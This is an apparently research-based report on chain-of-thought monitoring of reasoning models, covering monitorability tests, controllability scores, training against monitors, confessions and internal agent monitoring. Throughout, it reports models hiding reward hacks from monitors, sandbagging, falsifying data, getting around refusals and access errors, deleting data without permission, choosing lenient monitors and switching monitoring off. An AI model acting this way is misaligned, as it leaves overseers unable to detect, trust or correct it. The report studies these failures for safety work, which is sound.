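In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors also improved when they reasoned longer about a case, and they improved faster if they could read the watched model's reasoning. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, although monitors did very badly on one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user.

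Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability, which rose early in two of OpenAI's largest training runs and then changed little. OpenAI warned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by a factor of 100. A larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. A developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get nearly the same capability with better monitorability. OpenAI calls the extra computing power and slightly lower capability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and the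 middle-sized model did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. A company that serves millions of requests would have a strong reason to avoid the tax, according to Inc. Russia.

OpenAI also tried asking the monitored model about its conduct afterwards, with questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". This improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning that the model wrote before replying, so a developer who read only its replies would lose much of the benefit.

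The comparison with other companies' models covered only three that gave access to their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. An Anthropic experiment from April 2025 gives a rough idea of how often Claude mentions what influenced its answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

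Those percentages may understate what a monitor could learn from the reasoning. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed by other measures of faithfulness. A monitor that looked for more than an explicit mention might therefore do better than 25%.

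### Whether a model can control its reasoning

A chain of thought is more trustworthy as evidence if the model cannot shape it at will. Controllability is how well a model can shape its chain of thought when instructed to. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures controllability. Each task pairs an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as not to use the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

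The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models scored below 10% at following instructions about their reasoning, although the same models followed comparable instructions in their final answers between 38% and 69% of the time. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted in its reasoning that it had done so, and then used it four more times.

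The published figures for the highest score conflict. The Decoder gives 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives 15.4%. Both put DeepSeek R1 last, at 0.1%. The 13 models included three versions of Claude but again none of Gemini.

Larger open-weight models had more control over their reasoning than smaller ones. Longer chains of thought were harder to control, and reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The effects of length and reinforcement learning were reassuring because developers were relying on more of both to improve their models. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its score by at most four percentage points. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released that month, complied in only 0.3% of chains 10,000 characters long. OpenAI described its models' reasoning at the time as "generally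 interpretable and easy to monitor".

Controllability is only an indirect measure of whether a model could mislead a monitor. Avoiding a word is a different skill from leaving a plan out of the reasoning. A low score might also mean only that the model had never learned to apply instructions to its reasoning, in which case a change in training could raise the score quickly.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

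The score rose sharply within a few model generations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, compares chains of thought of similar length, since short ones are easier to control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests, and the card includes its results:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
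|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that followed the instruction (UK AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved without written reasoning (UK AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra alternated capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation and still got the right answer. Neither of the two older models did both on the same problem. UK AISI found that Astra's control also weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

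The last row of the table is arguably more important for monitoring. UK AISI made the models answer competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought. It then estimated how long a human would need to solve a problem that each model has a 50% chance of solving. Astra's figure is more than eight times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. But if the figure is roughly right, Astra can work out much more than earlier models without leaving any text for a monitor to read.

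OpenAI also ran its monitorability suite on both models without encouraging them to avoid detection, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It plotted the scores against output length because a single average would hide how much they vary with length. Reasoning-only monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, although the gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length. Full-context monitors also did significantly worse on Astra at most lengths, including the longest. Action-only monitors did better on Astra.

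Most of the decline in the reasoning-only scores occurs because Astra writes much shorter chains of thought than Sol at the same effort setting, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on two others. In one of those two, which uses health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave a medical argument that looked independent of that opinion.

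The models' wording also affected how much a monitor could detect. On a set of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol wrote more plainly that it was getting around the rules. OpenAI calls this pattern consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, in which a model finds reasons for a convenient conclusion, but does not consider it proof of deliberate concealment. UK AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than that of earlier models and with more unclear phrases.

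Only part of the improvement for action-only monitors came from Astra being more open than Sol. On two tests, Astra was clearly more open, as its final answers mentioned the hint more often. On a third, most of the difference came from two Sol cases in which a complicated sequence of events confused the monitor. On a fourth, Astra tried to conceal a violation just as Sol did, but less skilfully, and a later model might conceal one more skilfully.

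UK AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. It did not test whether the model could do so, did not have time to finish its tests on agents, and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. It also found that the summaries of reasoning that OpenAI gives to outside users were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. In those cases, an outside organisation that relied on the summaries would have nothing to monitor, even if the model had reasoned openly.

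### Why monitorability fell

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model partly with a technique that makes it more capable but hides some of its reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" but gave no details. Mint's *Caution* identifies the reported technique as recurrent depth, which makes reasoning more efficient by not writing it out in human language.

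A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through the same layers several times before writing each token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example did this four times per token, its 10,000-step plan would require as few as 25 tokens instead of 100. Korbak and colleagues warned about designs like this in 2025.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who led that paper and later worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the decline came from the models becoming more intelligent, not from changes in architecture. If architecture caused the decline, a developer could avoid it by using a different architecture, but if intelligence is the cause, every developer that builds a more capable model will face it.

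The OpenAI system card supports Korbak's view only in part. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the increase in controllability, but it does not say the same about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing. These changes are separate, and a model might gain control over what it writes through training but need to write less because of its architecture.

Training appears to account for at least some of the increase in control. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the CoT-Control researchers had found in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning. It had not found the cause when it released the model, but noticed that control had increased along with the ability to work without a chain of thought.

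A follow-up study in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), examined models from GPT-5 to Astra and found that several causes contribute. It reports that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. These findings make the two explanations in the dispute over Astra seem more compatible. General capability and architecture both affect how much a model needs to write, while training affects how well it can control what it writes.

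Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. However, the researchers used two indirect measures of monitorability and call both imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some of their tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The trend is therefore good evidence that reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring, but it does not show how quickly monitors will begin to fail.

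### Whether seeing the actions is enough

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, mostly against monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions caught far more of its sabotage attempts. This is the core of OpenAI's case that its monitoring still works, because the monitors it uses on Astra in practice see the full context, including actions, and an agent cannot delete a database without issuing the command. OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors can detect many kinds of severe misbehaviour from actions alone.

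The argument does not cover misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this and gives sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as an example. If an agent does poor work on a safety experiment, a monitor can tell from its actions that the work was poor, but not whether the agent could have done better. Reading the agent's chain of thought used to help answer such questions, and monitors that see only actions cannot replace it.

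OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as summarised by the newsletter thezvi, reports that the model is even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The newsletter's author agrees that this is true "for now" but expects reasoning monitors to lose most of their value in the cases that matter.

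In an experiment by UK AISI, described in the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw the actions without the full reasoning, but 51% when it saw the full reasoning as well.

OpenAI found in 2025 that monitors worked better with access to the reasoning, and other researchers have since found cases in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions did not. One possible explanation for UK AISI's result is that the agent's reasoning made its violations sound justified. In the debate experiments, weak judges likewise believed a lone advocate about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. UK AISI also warned that models from one family may share blind spots. It could not compare the results with those of another company's monitor because OpenAI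 had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

The result comes from a single simulation, and the card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop. If it holds up elsewhere, developers should not rely on one monitor that sees everything. They could run one monitor on the actions and another on the full record, and investigate if either raises an alarm. On UK AISI's records, that combination would have missed no more than 19% of the violations, but it would also have raised both monitors' false alarms.

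OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra stresses the need to audit models without relying on their chain of thought. The system card mentions activation monitoring and training models to confess. It also states that OpenAI will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. As Gizmodo noted, it does not say how OpenAI would define that limit, so outsiders cannot judge how close Astra or its successor has come to it.

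Pachocki was cautious about the trend in public. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) quotes him as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". He also called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable or completely evade their monitors. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Pachocki, a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, has since warned against a race into unmonitorability. In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

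### What fewer alarms mean

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitorability because its tests suggested that the model misbehaves less. In one test, OpenAI had Astra and Sol each redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. OpenAI's monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour. It flagged Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and Astra 34 times, a difference too large to be due to chance.

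But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less. Ignoring false alarms, the number of flags is the number of real cases multiplied by the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches). If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, Sol had about 91 and Astra about 92, so Astra behaved no better. Nobody knows the true recall for either model on these tasks, so the flags alone can't distinguish better behaviour from worse detection.

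Tests that examine a model's actions, regardless of what it wrote, are better evidence. OpenAI ran several, and Astra did better in most of them. After the Auto-review system refused a request, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. When they met other barriers, such as an access error, Sol looked for a way past in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work where neither model had instructions about when to ask for approval, harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases fell from 18.8% of cases with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. A shorter chain of thought can't explain these large differences.

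A model might also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned this possibility in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned it, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this check also depends on the models' written reasoning. A model that writes less has fewer chances to mention a suspicion, so some of the remaining tasks may also have involved one.

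Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found an even larger difference. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, so Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

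The problem extends beyond Astra. In a November study of six models, OpenAI found that they wrote down such a suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it analysed, Exame reports. This gap makes good conduct in that test a poor guide to conduct in real use, but it does not prove that the models behave differently there, because the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

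OpenAI's evidence makes it likely that Astra behaves better than Sol on the kinds of task it tested. The evidence is much weaker for rare or subtle misbehaviour. A monitor most needs the model's reasoning in those cases, and the number of flags would fall whether the model had stopped misbehaving or had stopped revealing its misbehaviour.

### Whether models report themselves

If monitors can learn less from a model's reasoning, developers might ask the model to report its own misbehaviour. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested whether models would do this without special training. The researchers gave four models a tool for reporting themselves to an AI or human monitor. The models were two versions of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the results are not direct evidence about GPT-6, Claude or Gemini.

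The tasks came from OpenAI's suite. Some included a hint, sometimes presented as leaked material, that might sway the model's answer to a mathematics or science question. Others asked for advice on topics such as personal finance and included details about the user, such as age, that might bias the reply. GPT-5 read each session and decided whether the model had misbehaved and how seriously.

When reporting was optional, the models filed about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one. Requiring them to use the reporting tools at least once raised this to 87, and rewarding them for using the tools raised it to 147. The number could exceed 100 because the models also filed reports when they had done nothing wrong. Nearly all the extra reports concerned minor or harmless conduct. The models almost never reported misbehaviour of medium severity, and never reported a high-severity case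 under any of the instructions.

Most of the models preferred the AI monitor to the human one because, they said, it was more efficient, although nothing in the tool descriptions supported this. Golchin and Wetter then offered the models a choice between the AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer. The models chose the AI or the junior reviewer most often and the lead reviewer almost never. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models look for the most lenient monitor. That is plausible, but models that had rated their own conduct as minor might also have been following the common office practice of not bothering senior staff with small matters.

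Some models also used a tool that switched monitoring off. When the software blocked a model's first two attempts to use its chosen tool, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned monitoring off in 47% of runs with two monitors available, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%.

Golchin and Wetter interpret the low reporting rates as unwillingness, because all four models are good at using tools. But to report a biased answer, a model also has to recognise that the answer is biased. DeepSeek-V4-Flash described one of its own lapses as minor, though GPT-5 had rated it as severe. DeepSeek may have been playing down the lapse or may have misjudged it, and the experiment can't establish which. More willingness to report would help only if the model was playing it down.

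## Experiments on training a model against its monitor

A developer whose monitor catches an agent cheating during training will want to train the cheating away. The obvious method is to put the monitor's verdict into the reward:

R = task score − λ × monitor score

The monitor score runs from 0 (nothing suspicious) to 1 (misbehaviour is certain), and λ sets how heavily that score counts against the agent. Suppose λ is 2 and the time-zone agent gets a task score of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. If the agent changes the test and writes in its reasoning that it did so to get a pass, the monitor score is 0.9 and R is −0.8. If it repairs the function, the monitor score is 0.05 and R is 0.9. But if it changes the test and calls the change a correction, and this misleads the monitor into giving a score of 0.05, R is also 0.9.

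Honest work and cheating that the monitor misses therefore both raise the reward. Increasing λ does not give them different rewards. When λ is 10, the open cheat earns −8, while the honest repair and the hidden cheat both earn 0.5.

A model trained against its monitor can learn to do the task honestly or to hide its cheating. Which it learns depends partly on which it happens to try, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If the agent cannot fix a bug, it never produces an honest repair that training could reinforce. Admitting failure gets a reward of about −0.1 when λ is 2, well below the reward for a hidden cheat. The risk that the model learns to hide its cheating is greatest when the monitor relies on the chain of thought, since a model can change what it writes there without changing what it does.

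### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

OpenAI tested training a model against its monitor in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, published in March 2025. The monitored model, a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, was being trained to write code that passed a project's tests. Flaws in the training setup let it pass without solving the problem, and it discovered two tricks that worked on almost any task by stopping the tests from running properly.

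The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored. It caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. It could supervise a stronger model here because that model kept writing down its intentions.

OpenAI then added a penalty to the reward for cheating that the monitor flagged. At first the model cheated less and solved more tasks properly than it did without the penalty. With further training it stopped stating its intention to cheat but still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor caught almost none of this, so the penalty would have looked successful to a team that checked only the alarms. OpenAI called this behaviour obfuscated reward hacking and advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

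That result is from 2025 and comes from one family of models on one kind of task, in environments where cheating was unusually easy. Later work has mostly supported it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists several studies in which models trained against a monitor learned to obscure their reasoning. It also cites evidence that grading only the output can have the same effect.

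*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that the loss of monitorability can be avoided if training also rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. The proposed reward is only a proxy, because reasoning can become more informative about the output in general without revealing the particular fact a monitor needs.

### Hidden hacks without a penalty

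Yan and Hewitt asked whether a flawed reward could make reasoning useless to a monitor even if no monitor took part in the training. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks. For each task, one copy of the model received a reward that matched the instructions, and another received a reward that favoured something else:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went to answers that exceeded it.
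- The model scored two answers that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward went to scores that favoured Google's Gemini over Claude.
- The model solved programming problems, and the flawed reward went to code that passed some of the tests but not all.

By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards hacked them in 87% of their outputs on average, while the control models produced such outputs 5% of the time. A monitor that read the task and the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the first task, models reasoned about how to stay within the word limit and then wrote up to three times the limit.

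This doesn't look much like deception. The prompt mentions the word limit but not the reward, so the model reasons about the limit, while training changes the output directly. The low monitorability also didn't depend on the instructions contradicting the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability stayed low in two of the three models. The third was easier to monitor because it listed the many topics it planned to cover, which suggested a long answer.

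The monitor in these tests never saw the outputs, and counting their words would have exposed the first hack immediately. A preference for Gemini is harder to catch because any one score could be an honest opinion, and the pattern appears only across many scores. A full-context monitor reviewing one session at a time could easily miss it.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prohibiting hacking in the prompt delayed and reduced it in four models but did not prevent it. When the models hacked anyway, they often hid or disguised the hack in their reasoning. One model correctly identified the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

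### Chains of thought graded by accident

OpenAI has had a policy against directly grading the chain of thought of its reasoning models. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had unknowingly broken this policy. A new automated system that scanned past training runs found that some graders, the language models that score a model's work during reinforcement learning, had been able to read the chain of thought. This happened in the runs that produced GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not in those for GPT-5.5.

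OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It shared an early draft with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the evidence. Graders that could read the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not. The affected models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the relevant stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had.

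Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its remaining doubts are mainly about small effects in very large runs. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning, but have slightly different prompts, might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could not detect a change in 1% of the scores. The affected graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training samples. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, a change in 1% of those scores would have affected 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than almost any published experiment on the question has used.

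Redwood gives an example of what the tests could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of the affected samples, or 15 in every million samples overall, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it, while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before and its monitorability score did not change. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed something like this. Even then, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful act. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had a bad goal, and they might pass the problem on by training later models on its outputs.

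This seems a fair assessment, although it depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood notes that OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions after seeing the review, but that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence.

Anthropic had made comparable mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects them from Anthropic's own safety documents. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning to the reward, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this.

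The larger error affected 8% of samples, so anyone who read 100 random samples of what the graders received would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that rewrites only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that building a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

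Redwood adds that protecting readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, because Anthropic did not rely much on it in arguing that the models were safe. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of grading. OpenAI's scan later showed that it had not, so a developer's belief that it has followed this policy is weak evidence until someone checks the training runs.

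Ordinary training on outputs may be a bigger problem than accidental grading of the chain of thought. Redwood thinks Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. It guesses that this is mostly because the effects of output training carry over to Claude's reasoning, since Claude does not distinguish sharply between its thinking and its answers. A strict ban on grading the chain of thought would not prevent this.

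### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

OpenAI kept its policy after the incident. When it began publishing controllability scores in March 2026, it restated its commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. The policy is meant to leave the model a private space during training, where nothing it writes can reduce its reward and it therefore has no incentive to leave anything out. OpenAI has acknowledged that indirect pressures remain. For example, a model may earn a high reward more easily by avoiding lines of thought that tend to end in bad answers.

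The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, takes a softer position in its January 2026 issue brief. It recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice. It accepts that process supervision, which grades a model's individual steps, might be worth some loss of monitorability. It also declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, since public scrutiny could tempt companies to tidy the text.

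Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies keep to any of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers give third parties access to chains of thought and publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the reasoning helps them detect it. The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed the full set.

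A developer that bans grading the chain of thought can still monitor it. OpenAI does so both during reinforcement learning and after release. Under such a ban, a flagged sample has to keep the reward it earned, even though training then strengthens the cheat. Discarding flagged samples recreates the original problem in a milder form, because the model would learn nothing from the cheats it described openly and would still be rewarded for those it did not.

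### Repairing the environment or stopping the run

Developers can instead use a flag to find and fix a flaw in the task. If the monitor shows that the time-zone agent is rewriting tests, they can make the test files read-only. Rewriting tests then no longer raises the task score, whether or not the agent reveals the attempt in its chain of thought. This is the strongest argument for keeping a monitor out of the reward, because a single chain of thought that openly describes a cheat can expose a flaw that the model also exploited in many attempts where it was less open.

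Repairs also have limits, because the developer can fix only the flaws somebody finds, and the model may already have learned to look for others. A commenter in the forum thread *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic* notes that a developer cannot simply undo an update after a million further training steps. Penalising saved examples of the cheat at that point might leave some of its effects behind. The commenter thinks the safest course is to restart the run with repaired environments. That could be very expensive for a frontier model, so a developer might prefer to return to a version saved before the cheating spread.

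Such decisions still favour models that the monitor does not flag. Redwood warns that selecting against the reward hacking a developer observes might favour misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected. But the pressure should be much weaker than that from a penalty in the reward. A developer who decides ten times whether to stop a run selects on at most ten yes-or-no signals from the monitor, compared with one for every sample when the verdict enters the reward. The danger grows if the developer automates the decision and repeats it until the monitor stops flagging the model.

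Anthropic has also tried to limit the damage from cheating that training fails to prevent. In its earlier experiments, models that learned to game their rewards went on to deceive in other ways, including by sabotaging code meant to monitor them. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes Anthropic's response, inoculation prompting, which explicitly permits the cheating during training so that the model doesn't generalise from it to malicious behaviour. The method does not remove the cheating, but a model with permission to cheat may also have less reason to hide it.

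### Rewarding an honest confession

Another approach gives the model a separate place to report what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), published in December of that year, describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the confession, when a system message asks for one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer:

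answer reward = task score

confession reward = honesty score

If the time-zone agent changes the test and admits it, it keeps the full task score and earns a full honesty score. Under the single reward R, the admission would have lowered its reward by 1.8 points. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those numbers although the counts were wrong, but admitted in its confession that it had not complied.

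Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2026) compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and collect a reward while keeping what it gained from the offence.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not of violations, so it does not give the method's recall. The model would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed if it broke instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI says most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not noticed.

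In a further experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool, and used that grader to score both its answers and its confessions. The weak grader's scores for the answers rose, while a stronger evaluator's scores for them fell. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed in nearly every case where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the grader.

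That explanation is plausible for a model that cares only about its reward on the present task. It is weaker for a model with a goal beyond that task, which would have a reason not to confess because developers might respond by repairing an environment or retraining the model. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data.

Confessions also worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought, so they might remain useful as models write down less of their reasoning. They do seem to need training, since the models that Golchin and Wetter tested had not been trained to report themselves and seldom did so when reporting was optional. Simpler training for honesty may also help. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on situations in which models say things they believe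 to be false. The best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception.

### Training for readable reasoning

A developer could also reward the chain of thought for being informative, without judging whether what it contains is good or bad. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this by measuring how much the reasoning helps to predict the output. The model answers the same prompt x several times. For attempt i, with reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, the reward is

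rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × log[ P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output and the average runs over the reasoning from all the attempts, including attempt i. Suppose the time-zone agent makes four attempts, and in one of them it changes the test. If that output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the logarithm is about 0.83. If all four chains of thought contained the same vague remarks, the output would be equally likely after each and the reward would be zero.

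This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It could still raise this reward by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase means that it will cheat. Anwar and colleagues discourage this with a constraint that penalises the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs.

They tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that they had first trained to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning:

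| Training | Attempts that cheated | Genuine solutions | Cheats flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Then trained for informative reasoning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same, with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheats. Without the constraint, even fewer cheats went undetected, but the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of the attempts that didn't involve cheating, and the model solved far fewer problems.

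The method also helped when reasoning had become too terse. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter chains of thought, which lowered its monitorability, as judged by another model. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It did not meaningfully increase the model's control over its reasoning, which would have been worrying. These results are early, and the test of deliberate evasion used a model far less capable than the ones developers most need to monitor.

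Yan and Hewitt propose a different remedy for hacks that models learn from flawed rewards. They show a language model some outputs from the training run with their rewards, and ask it to work out what the reward favours. Then they train the original model again with that description added to half of its attempts, so it learns to state the aim in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, and one model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" before producing one.

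The retrained models still hacked the reward 79% of the time, and the monitor raised more false alarms on models that had learned from a correct reward. The descriptions may be more useful than the retraining. According to one, the reward favoured whichever response Gemini had written, regardless of quality. That is enough information for a developer to find and fix the flaw in the reward.

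## Monitors in daily use at AI companies

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach some of the company's internal systems and read the code behind its safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models, was monitoring 99.9% of these agents' traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor's records show how often it raised an alarm, but they can't be used to work out how often it should have, because the traffic came from real work and nobody had independently established which cases were misaligned.

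### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

The monitor received all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought, its commands and their results. According to Tarre, it reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and classified any suspicious behaviour by category and severity. Serious cases went to the safety and security teams. Staff read only the sessions that looked problematic, which limited how much they saw of their colleagues' work.

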